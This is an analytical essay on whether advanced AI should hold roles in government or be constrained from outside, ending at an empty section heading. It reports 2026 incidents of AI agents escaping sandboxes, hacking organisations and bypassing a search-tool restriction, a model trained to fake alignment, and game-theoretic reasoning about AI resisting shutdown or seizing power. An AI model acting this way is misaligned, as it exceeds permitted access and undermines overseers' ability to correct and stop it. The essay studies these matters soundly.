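# Hybrid human-AI co-governance and the limits of constraining advanced AI from outside

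## Constraint from outside and a role inside government

Governments and companies have mostly tried to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) within limits by testing it, restricting who may use it and passing laws about it. A smaller group of writers argues that such limits will not be enough once AI systems become much more capable than the people who supervise them. They argue that AI should therefore have a recognised role in governing institutions, as an adviser, a delegate or a partner. The idea has some official precedent, since the United Arab Emirates has announced an AI system as an advisory member of its cabinet and Albania has given one the title of minister. However, people who discuss the idea often use the same words for different arrangements.

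*Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, is an early statement of the more familiar approach. It proposed that the leading developers coordinate, perhaps by agreeing on how fast capability may grow each year. It also proposed an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect and audit the largest projects and restrict their deployment. Researchers would look for technical ways to make superintelligence safe. Under this plan only people would govern AI, whereas co-governance gives an AI system a recognised role alongside people in a governing institution.

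### Alignment, corrigibility and oversight

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the intentions of the people it acts for. According to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), those people could be developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. An AI system in a health ministry would have obligations to the company that built it, to the ministry, to the official using it and, less directly, to patients. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on how autonomous AI systems fail, treats conflicts between such obligations as only partly technical, because someone has to decide whose interests take precedence.

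Corrigibility is a system's acceptance of correction, restriction and shutdown by people. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates four conditions for it that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. A corrigible system shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button or to press it itself, which rules out a system that misbehaves in order to get switched off. Any system it builds must also obey shutdown commands. While nobody presses the button, it does its ordinary task. Removing the incentive to resist is difficult because a system cannot finish its task once it is off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on.

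*Core Safety Values* includes a proof that corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and net benefit are logically independent. A well-meaning system might refuse a correction it judges mistaken, while a badly aimed one might accept repair at once. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible system, which defers to legitimate principals (the people entitled to instruct it), from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. In government, a submissive system would divert medicine to a minister's home district if the minister told it to. Nobody yet knows how to build a system that reliably defers to legitimate authority and also refuses misuse.

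Oversight means that people watch an AI system, approve its actions, correct it and, if necessary, stop it. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews each action before the system carries it out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an agent that asks before it completes an expensive purchase, and adds that, safety concerns aside, users may prefer to grant agents more autonomy as they become more capable and reliable. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation with too little scrutiny, weakens oversight. A wide capability gap between an AI system and the people who oversee it also weakens oversight, because reviewers can approve proposals they do not understand.

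### Technical and legal constraint

External constraints are limits that people place on an AI system from outside, such as technical restrictions, monitoring, laws, audits, licences and pauses. They are supposed to hold whatever the system is inclined to do.

OpenAI's current safeguards are an example of technical constraint from outside. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for storing and sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes layers of protection at successive stages of a model's life. During research, engineers run the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Once staff begin to use it, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. Before outsiders get access, engineers add safeguards that block misuse. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens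 model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, because the July incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. This approach, known as defence in depth, uses several independent safeguards so that if one fails, the others still work.

The European Union's AI Act is the obvious example of a legal constraint. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who said in September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall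 AI models". The law has a limit that matters for advanced systems, which a Commission official described in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing unless a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Enforcement is also slower than the incidents it concerns. The Commission wrote to OpenAI and to Anthropic, another leading developer, in October. When Newsit published *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, the Commission had sent only requests for information, and formal investigations were possible in December or January.

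Companies sometimes limit themselves when no law requires it. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public in September 2026. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safety and security measures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants a law that would let regulators block a commercial release, or even a company's internal training, if they judged the risk unacceptable.

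### A ladder of roles

Co-governance comes in degrees. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scale, inspired by the levels for self-driving cars, of how far a company or government hands its decisions about AI to citizens' assemblies and similar bodies. At the lowest level, the authority decides everything itself. At the next, an assembly's conclusions inform the authority but do not bind it. Higher up, the assembly writes the decision and the authority may only amend or veto it. At the level after that, the decision is binding, and at the next, a binding process starts automatically whenever a stated condition occurs. At the top, the assembly also controls when and how such processes run. The scale describes a transfer of power to people, but much the same questions arise when an AI system takes the assembly's place, along with a sharper one about who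 is accountable for the outcome.

| Role of the AI system | Who sets the agenda | Who decides | Who answers for the result | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Officials | Officials | Officials | Officials, at any time |
| Adviser | Officials, with the adviser's choice of options shaping theirs | Officials | Officials | Officials, by rejecting the advice |
| Participant with a vote | The whole body, including the AI system | The body, by majority | The human members for their votes; for the AI system's vote, whoever the law names | The body, by a new vote, or the authority above it |
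| Delegate with a mandate | The legislature sets the purpose; the AI system picks the cases | The AI system, within the mandate | Those who gave the mandate and those who supervise it | The legislature or supervisor, by suspending or ending the mandate |
| Standing authority | The AI system | The AI system | Nobody, unless the law names someone | Those with the power to change the founding law |

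Co-governance begins when an AI system serves as an adviser, because a system used only as a tool has no recognised role. Delegation begins when the system has authority to make specified kinds of decisions. A mandate states the purpose, scope and duration of that authority.

Accountability means having to disclose and justify decisions to a body that can impose consequences. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in dividing it into transparency, answerability and the possibility of sanction. An AI system can produce records and reasons, but sanctioning it is harder because, as Rost observes, replacing personnel has no equivalent when the agent is not a person. Accountability therefore falls on the people around the system, which is fair only if they had real control over what it did.

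### Dividing a scarce vaccine

Suppose a country of ten million people buys two million doses of a new vaccine during an epidemic and expects no more for six months. Each person needs one dose. Older people die of the disease most often, nurses and bus drivers are the most likely to spread it, and one remote province has no intensive care. Scientists do not yet know whether the vaccine stops transmission or only prevents severe illness. Allocating the doses requires political judgement, which means deciding what a community should do when facts are uncertain and its members' values conflict.

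When the AI system is a tool, a health minister's staff write three plans and ask it to estimate the deaths under each. The minister picks the plan that puts older people first, defends her choice in parliament and can change it days later. If her analysts distrust the estimates, they can switch to a different model without telling anyone.

The system becomes an adviser when a regulation requires the ministry to obtain and publish its recommendation before each allocation. If it recommends nurses first, the minister may still favour older people, but she now has to explain why she rejected published advice, and her opponents will quote that advice if deaths rise. She keeps the decision, but the system now influences it. The system has also chosen which options to compare, so she may never have seen a plan for the remote province.

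In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a simpler version of this arrangement. It allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that scores the risk of reoffending. Rost reads the ruling as allowing the program to inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost thinks this limit is sustainable while the capability gap is modest, because judges can still form their own view. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) similarly argues that algorithms should assist political decision-makers but not replace them, because the final decision in a democracy rests with the people.

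Next, parliament hands the allocation to a board of eight people and the AI system, with one vote each. When the board chooses between two plans, the system's vote is decisive only if the other eight split evenly. If each person voted independently and was equally likely to choose either plan, that would happen in 70 of 256 cases, or about 27% of the time. If the system voted the same way, each human member would have the same chance of casting the deciding vote. The vote itself therefore gives the system no special power, and any extra influence would have to come from drafting the options or persuading colleagues beforehand. It is harder to hold anyone responsible for the system's vote than for the others. The eight people can explain their votes to parliament and lose their seats. Parliament could summon the ministry that installed the system or the company that trained it, but neither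 cast the system's vote.

As a delegate, the system no longer needs a majority. Parliament passes a law under which, for six months, the system assigns the available doses each week so as to minimise deaths, provided that no region receives less than 80% of its share by population. Lorries leave on the system's order, without a minister's signature. Parliament is responsible for the terms of the law, and a named official is responsible for supervision and can suspend the system, though suspension cannot undo doses already given. Much of the political judgement now lies in how the mandate is worded. A mandate to minimise deaths tends to favour the old, whereas one to minimise years of life lost would send more doses to the young. The wording still leaves some choices to the system. If the virus spreads fastest in prisons, the system might supply prisoners first, which would comply with the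 mandate but surprise the legislators who wrote it.

A standing authority would manage medical supplies under a permanent law. The system would decide when a shortage exists, which goal to pursue and whether to hold doses back for the next epidemic. Parliament could still repeal the law, but after some years the ministry might no longer employ anyone who knew how to do the work. Rost analyses, but does not propose, a version with more limits, in which a system far more capable than any human institution has authority over a defined domain. People can suspend, replace or dissolve the system, and it needs their periodic reauthorisation. The need for reauthorisation places it between a delegate and a standing authority.

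### Neighbouring arrangements

Several other practices resemble co-governance. *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2025) sorts the relations between governments and algorithms by preposition. Government *through* algorithms uses them as supervised tools, as when a tax office applies fixed rules to standard returns. Government *with* algorithms is a partnership, and the paper's example is a planning platform that models the effects of policies while human planners deliberate. Government *of* algorithms sets rules for the relationship itself, and the paper puts the EU's AI Act in this category. Regulation of AI is government *of* algorithms and gives the AI system no part in governing.

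In their scheme, government *by* algorithm shifts significant decision-making to the system, as when a policing platform chooses where patrols go. Other writers use the term for almost any use of algorithms to influence or run public functions such as policing, transport or land registration. That looser sense includes a lot of software with no recognised role in any institution. Government by algorithm overlaps with co-governance mainly at the upper end of the ladder, where an AI system holds decision-making authority by law.

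Technocracy, or rule by experts, is a claim about who deserves power. The closest idea in Rost's survey is what the political theorist Robert Dahl called guardianship, the doctrine that people with superior knowledge should govern. Dahl rejected it, arguing that no group could in practice be knowledgeable and virtuous enough to govern this way. Some arguments for co-governance resemble guardianship with an AI as the guardian, and they raise the same problem of legitimacy, which is whether the guardian has the right to govern, however well it might do so. But an AI adviser does not rule anyone, and a person might favour giving AI a role for safety reasons even if they doubt its wisdom.

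A civil servant who asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter is using it as a tool, and no rule obliges anyone to consider its output. But if every official in the health ministry asked the same chatbot the vaccine question, it could influence the allocation more than a formal adviser would, and there would be no published recommendation for anyone to contest. In the extreme case, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "passive loss of control", over-reliance on AI for important decisions undermines human control. Formal recognition would at least create a record of this influence.

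### Constraint and co-governance together

An AI system can hold any of these roles under external constraints, because how much authority it has and how tightly people limit it are separate choices. The system that allocates vaccine under a mandate could run on isolated machines connected only to the vaccine depots. Auditors could check its weekly decisions against the 80% rule, and if the country belonged to the EU, the Commission could still order the withdrawal of the underlying model. A system used only as a tool can also operate with hardly any constraint, as when an official gives a chatbot free access to a ministry's email.

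Central banks combine outside constraint with a role inside government, using human delegates. Legislatures let appointed experts set interest rates and constrain those experts with mandates, published minutes and compulsory testimony. Rost argues that this works because the gap in expertise is limited: legislators, with help from staff economists, can tell whether a bank is meeting its inflation target and can replace its leadership if it is not.

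The disagreement is therefore about what constraint can achieve alone. It extends to AI companies. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports that rival leaders have criticised Anthropic's position on how much decision-making authority people should eventually delegate to AI. Relying on constraint requires it to keep working as the capability gap widens. Advocates of co-governance doubt that it will, but that doubt alone does not justify giving AI a role in government. Rost's own specification assumes a system that at least attempts to fulfil its mandate, and he accepts that the governance framework is moot if alignment remains unsolved at that level of capability. Advocates have to show both that constraint alone will fall short and that a role in government would supply some of the missing safety. Otherwise, a system that had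 escaped its constraints would also hold public authority.

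## The argument from the limits of outside constraint

The safety case for giving AI a role in government has four premises and a conclusion:

1. External constraint works only while the people who oversee an AI system can judge what it does.
2. The capability gap between AI systems and their overseers is widening.
3. Competition between companies and between countries loosens constraints.
4. An AI system with a recognised stake in an institution has more reason to keep that institution's rules.
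5. Governments should therefore give advanced AI systems such a stake.

The claims about oversight, capability and competition are reasons to expect constraint to fail eventually. The claim about stakes is a reason to think giving AI a role in government would make up for some of that failure. Someone could accept all four claims and still reject the conclusion, because a public role might add more danger than the stake removes, or because a better option might exist, such as not building the most capable systems. Some advocates also hold that symbiosis between people and AI is the only stable outcome, but the argument does not depend on that.

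### Proving that a system is safe

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to think that oversight has limits. They argued that no general procedure can decide whether a superintelligence, an AI system far more intelligent than any person, will harm people. The proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church each showed that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

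A perfect harm checker would take any program and correctly report whether running it would harm people. For any program T, one can write a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when T stops. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether T stops, for every T, which Turing and Church showed to be impossible. So there can be no perfect harm checker. To apply this result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate any other program, that it takes the state of the world as its input and that it has at least one harmful action available.

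The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Under the paper's definition, a control strategy contains a system only if it stops the system when there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. A regulator does not have to do both. It could allow only programs shown to be safe, which would block many harmless programs but would not require a perfect harm checker. It could also limit how long a program runs. There is no general way to tell whether a program will ever do a certain thing, but anyone with enough computing power can find out whether it does so in its first million steps by simulating them. In the 2021 abstract, Alfonseca and colleagues call only "total containment" impossible, which is a more cautious claim than the one in the 2016 abstract.

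Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument does not rule out practical work on making future systems safe. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are right to feel safe for practical purposes, but they doubt that this confidence extends to superintelligence. Formal verification, or mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. But they argue that a machine built to tackle epidemics or poverty would have to be too general for such methods.

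They illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. When they wrote, no one had managed to analyze about 40 programs with only five internal states. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled all of them. The general problem is unsolvable, but people solved those particular cases with enough work. An AI developer likewise has to establish the safety of one system at a time.

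The theorem also gives no reason to prefer co-governance to constraint. If nobody can prove that a superintelligence is safe on an isolated computer, nobody can prove that it is safe in charge of a health ministry. The case for co-governance therefore depends on how constraint performs in practice.

### The incidents of 2026

Constraint failed in practice several times in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents at four developers. Hugging Face detected a break-in about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. Meta and Google reported similar intrusions during security tests. Google's intrusions happened in May, but the company disclosed them only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* inquired about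 them.

Human error contributed to some of these failures. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that four Anthropic models reached outside systems because a testing partner had left internet access on by mistake. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. While attempting an impossible task, one model gained administrator access to another organisation's system and obtained someone's personal data.

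Other agents exceeded their instructions while looking for information. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes OpenAI agents that took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. These incidents did not appear to expose confidential information, but OpenAI considered them serious enough to warn the agencies. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

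The clearest evidence about oversight comes from an incident that September, described in ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*. An OpenAI research agent was assigned to identify a person from biographical clues. When its search tool did not supply the answer, it found an unauthorised way to consult an outside chatbot. Monitoring software raised the alarm within about 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it about three minutes later, but the automatic stop did not work as expected. Staff were unsure whether to end the experiment, and nobody stopped it by hand until about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement.

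In this case the monitoring worked and a person saw the alert, so the overseers had no trouble judging what the system was doing. The failures were in the mechanism for stopping the agent and in the staff's understanding of when to use it. Engineers can fix both without changing the AI system's political status. OpenAI added two barriers and says either one would have prevented the outside contact. It also moved the training of its most advanced models to a stored collection of web pages with no access to the live internet. Anthropic also removed live internet access from its internal tests.

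The same reply applies to most of the year's incidents. Outside constraint detected them, through monitoring software, reviews of old test runs, a victim's security team or a newspaper's questions, and companies then tightened their constraints. The record is therefore good evidence that companies had not constrained their systems well enough, but weak evidence that constraint cannot work.

Advocates of co-governance can answer that the record contains only the incidents that somebody noticed, and that a more capable system might hide what it was doing. Salib and Goldstein take one experiment as a warning. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a misaligned version of Claude, which then reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed every evaluation. If a system did this without being trained to, a lack of recorded incidents would not be reassuring. But hidden misalignment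 would be just as hard to detect in an AI that advised the cabinet, and the consequences of missing it could be worse.

Isolation also has a practical limit. As ynet reports, OpenAI says it cannot completely disconnect its training infrastructure because running and supervising experiments requires outside connections. A system that no one can communicate with is also useless. Some risk will remain as long as people want to use advanced AI, so the question is whether they can keep reducing that risk as the systems improve.

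### Whether the capability gap is widening

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) collects forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's Sam Altman expects this before 2029, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gives it a 50% chance by 2030. In a survey of thousands of AI researchers, the aggregate forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The dates vary widely, but each forecast implies that AI systems will become more capable relative to their overseers.

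The relevant gap, however, is between an AI system and its overseers using all their tools. The monitoring software that flagged OpenAI's agent processed the activity far faster than a person could have. If such tools improve as quickly as the systems they monitor, people might keep up for some time, although they would have to trust the tools. A gap in general ability also matters less where results are easy to check. A health minister who could not have devised a vaccine schedule can still count how many doses reached each province.

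How fast the gap widens depends partly on companies' choices. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei is most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors faster than people can follow. It also reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it to speed up further development. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman of OpenAI have proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Measures like these are external constraints on the gap. If they worked, overseers would have more time to develop better ways of checking what AI systems do.

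### Competition and the pauses

The best evidence that competition loosens constraints is a change in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company's safety thus came to depend partly on its rivals' progress. Hindustan Times reports that, in the filing for its stock market listing in October, Anthropic also warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

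Competition between countries has a similar effect. Condon reports that in September President Donald Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" because, he said, the United States was leading China by a lot. KTVU quotes Amodei's view that authoritarian states must not build AI first, one of his reasons for calling a halt to development infeasible and undesirable.

Companies have nevertheless paused some AI development. OpenAI halted some work in the summer, after the Hugging Face break-in, and stopped training and testing its most advanced models for 11 days in September, resuming training on 1 October. Anthropic also paused some training. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that the company had said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some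 AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward. On 30 November, 11 days after its stock market debut, Anthropic announced a delay to its next model. UA.News reports that Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if progress on security was unsatisfactory by January.

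So competition had not removed the companies' ability to restrain themselves, even when they had strong financial reasons to continue. It may have limited their restraint, since the pauses lasted days or weeks and smaller research projects continued during Anthropic's delay. Some of the restraint also served the companies' own interests. According to the filing, an earlier delay of more than a month was meant to protect Anthropic's models and intellectual property from theft, which a company might want even if it cared little about public safety.

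Amodei has concluded that voluntary measures are not enough and that only a law can make every company comply. That is a natural response to competition, because a company does not fall behind by following a rule that also binds its rivals. Giving an AI system a seat in government would not change that competition. Competition might even make co-governance more dangerous if governments rushed to appoint AI systems before testing them properly. It could also speed up gradual disempowerment as institutions copied one another.

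### How a stake could change a system's incentives

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in detail that giving AI a stake would make it safer. They ask what a misaligned system would rationally do under current law, which treats it as its owner's property. The owner has good reason to switch the system off or retrain it, because a better-aligned replacement would be worth more. Like almost any system with a goal, the system has good reason to resist.

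They model this as a game between two players, AIs and humans. Each can leave the other alone or attack it, which means trying to disempower it permanently. Attacks by humans include shutting the AI system down or retraining it. The payoffs measure how far each side achieves its goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000; humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000; humans 0 |
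| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0; humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by also holding back. Whatever humans do, then, AIs do better by attacking, and the same reasoning applies to humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

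Threats of punishment do not change the result, because a system that already expects its owner to switch it off has nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be switched off might help, but not reliably. Suppose that humans honour such a right but still make AIs work mostly for human purposes, and that this gives AIs 1,500 and humans 3,500. AIs prefer obeying to attacking, since 1,500 is more than 1,000, and humans prefer this arrangement to leaving AIs alone, since 3,500 is more than 3,000. However, if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement would work, because AIs would need more than 1,000 to obey and humans more than 3,000 to keep the arrangement, with only 3,999 to share. AIs would also have reason to doubt a promise that left humans worse off every day they kept it.

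Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A system might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and either side can still attack at any time. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could gain from a surprise attack. Trade creates new wealth, so humans have a selfish reason to honour the contracts.

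This does not remove the danger of attack, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. A side that expects the other to attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. The game is now a stag hunt, in which cooperation is best for both players but only if each trusts the other to cooperate. How much trust they need depends on the value of trade. If all future trade is worth 5,001, a player should cooperate only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the other will. At 6,000 the threshold falls to 50%, and at 14,000 it falls to 10%. Trade worth only slightly more than a successful attack would therefore do little for safety.

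The model also leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein suggest that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But on their own numbers, if each exchange were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, and the surprise attack would remain more attractive. Very frequent trade would reduce the problem, since little time would pass between exchanges.

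People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that you can benefit from hiring someone who is worse than you at a job. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour would lose $500 in fees by doing it, so she does better to pay a slower accountant $300. An AI system short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for something more valuable. But Salib and Goldstein accept that if the system were short of energy, which people also need to live, it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

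The larger argument requires a capability gap wide enough to defeat constraint but not so wide that the system no longer needs people. Salib and Goldstein say that rights make a difference only for systems in this middle range. People can control a weak system without offering it anything, and a system that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself would gain nothing from a bargain. They think the middle range could be very wide and last a long time. Still, if the gap keeps widening, it eventually becomes a reason to distrust the stake as well as constraint.

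The evidence they cite for peace through trade comes from studies of people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These studies show that an economic stake can change how groups of people behave towards each other, but people have roughly equal abilities and cannot copy themselves, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to AI.

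The incidents of 2026 also fit the model poorly, because it assumes a system that weighs the long-term value of cooperation against the value of an attack. OpenAI's agent in September only needed the answer to a search task. According to ynet, Anthropic found that most of its cases followed the same pattern, in which an AI model met an obstacle and looked for a way round it instead of stopping. A bank account or a seat on a board would not have changed that behaviour, because nothing suggests that the AI models were seeking security or status. A stake might matter for more strategic systems in future, but it does not address the failures that companies have recorded.

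### From private rights to public office

Salib and Goldstein's argument for giving AI systems private-law rights does not extend easily to political office. They say that their framework makes no strong prediction about political rights such as voting. If politics is mostly a contest over public money, people would lose what AI systems gain, and would have a lasting reason to take the rights back. Political rights might help AI systems protect their contracts from hostile laws, but foreign companies and non-citizens can usually enforce contracts without the vote, because governments benefit from their business. Salib and Goldstein even suggest that the law might forbid AI systems to invest in political influence, so that they cannot turn wealth into power over people.

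An office also differs from a contract in that its decisions bind everyone under the institution's authority, whereas a contract binds only the parties who agree to it. For example, a buyer can refuse the price an AI system asks for a vaccine formula, but if the system allocates the country's only two million doses, a bus driver who receives none cannot refuse that decision.

Holding an office could also make it easier for an AI system to break the rules. Suppose that a system values its continuing role at 100 units and a successful seizure of control at 1,000, and that a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. If an attempt has a 5% chance of success, it is worth 50 on average, so the system does better by keeping the rules. A public office might double the value of the role to 200. But if access to records, budgets and officials raised the chance of success to 25%, an attempt would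 be worth 250, and the system would do better by breaking the rules. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why advocates have to show that an office adds more to what the system could lose than to what it could expect to gain by abusing its position.

A misaligned system with an official role could do harm without trying to seize power. The adviser in the vaccine example could leave out a plan it did not favour, and the delegate could follow the wording of its mandate while pursuing another aim. Officials would carry out the delegate's decisions because the law required them to. By contrast, when a system breaks out of a test environment, the breakout shows that something has gone wrong, and engineers can switch the system off without parliament's approval.

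Salib and Goldstein consider a similar worry about private rights. Rights allow AI systems to gather resources, which might make a dangerous but beatable system unbeatable. They reply that, in their model, such a system would have attacked anyway, so rights at worst delay the conflict. They also propose duties alongside the rights, including a ban on AI systems improving themselves without human oversight and a requirement that they report how they use computing power. However, the reply depends on the prediction that conflict is otherwise almost certain. A government that thinks constraint has a reasonable chance of working would give up more by granting power early.

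It is also unclear which system would hold the stake. Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player, which they think might be accurate if one advanced system existed in many copies with the same goals. But a government would appoint one model from one company. This would give a rival company's model no reason to behave, and the appointed model might be obsolete within a year. Unless it cared what happened to its successor, it would have little to gain from the institution's long-term survival.

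### Slowing down or not building

The argument presents a choice between constraining very capable AI systems and giving them a role, but people could also decide not to build them. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Andrea Miotti, a campaigner, has called for a ban by international treaty. A reply to him, Persuasion's *the misguided panic about superintelligence*, treats runaway superintelligence as a persistent theme of science fiction, although its author agrees that advanced AI deserves thoughtful regulation. If the reply is right, neither a ban nor a public role for AI is needed to protect people from superintelligence.

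Amodei wants to slow development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he argued that safety measures needed time to catch up. His second essay, in November, set out principles for a federal law. UA.News reports that companies would have to assess risks before each new round of training, before using a model internally, and before releasing it. Independent experts would work inside each company, with the same access as employees, to check whether it followed its own safety rules. InfoCity adds that he wants compulsory pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations of models, though this detail rests on a brief secondary report.

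The usual objection is that nobody could enforce a halt. In 2023 OpenAI's founders argued that the cost of building superintelligence was falling every year while the number of developers rose, so stopping it would require something like worldwide surveillance, and even that might not work. Salib and Goldstein think a ban on dangerous systems might be wise if feasible, but they see serious political and practical barriers, so they ask what to do if development continues. These are good reasons to doubt a permanent global ban, but they apply less strongly to a slowdown among the few companies at the frontier. Several of those companies have already paused on their own and now say they want binding rules.

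Slowing down is also an external constraint, and competition could undermine it like any other. But it is easier to reverse than co-governance, which is an advantage when nobody knows how dangerous the next systems will be. OpenAI ended its September pause after 11 days, once it had made further repairs. Salib and Goldstein admit that legal rights for AI might be hard to withdraw once AI systems were part of everyday life, although they expect people to unite against those rights after a disaster. An AI system could be just as hard to remove from a ministry that had lost the skill to do the work itself.

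## Evidence that AI can improve public decisions

Some people want AI in government for reasons mostly unrelated to safety. They think it would make public decisions better informed, fairer or easier for opponents to accept. They claim that AI predicts better than officials do, can help citizens who disagree find common ground, and can design better rules. In the vaccine example, an AI system might forecast deaths under each plan, help older people and bus drivers agree on priorities, or write the formula for dividing the doses. A system could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the others, so each claim needs its own evidence.

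### Predicting who will return to court

The best-known early evidence concerns bail. After an arrest, a US judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, based largely on what the judge expects the defendant to do if released. A 2017 working paper by Kleinberg and colleagues, published as a journal article in 2018, compared judges' choices with a machine learning model's predictions. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest of the working paper, courts that used the model to choose whom to detain could reduce failures to appear by 24.7% and other crimes by 11.1% without jailing more people. Alternatively, they could jail 42% fewer people with no rise in failures to appear.

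These figures come from a simulation, and the researchers had to work around a gap in the data. As the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* explains, a court finds out if a released defendant misses a hearing, but nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have come back. Kleinberg and colleagues relied partly on the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. This let them take the people a lenient judge had released, whose behaviour they knew, and have the model pick some of them to jail until its jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. If the remaining defendants behaved better than those the stricter judge had released, the model had chosen better.

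Bail suits this kind of test because the outcome is clear within months and much of the judge's task is prediction. But a judge might care more about violent crime than about missed hearings, or worry about racial disparities. If she releases more people than she would by following the model, she might be predicting badly, or she might think it worse to jail an unconvicted person than to risk a missed hearing. A better model would improve her predictions, but she would still have to decide how much risk justifies jailing someone.

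### Forecasting political and economic events

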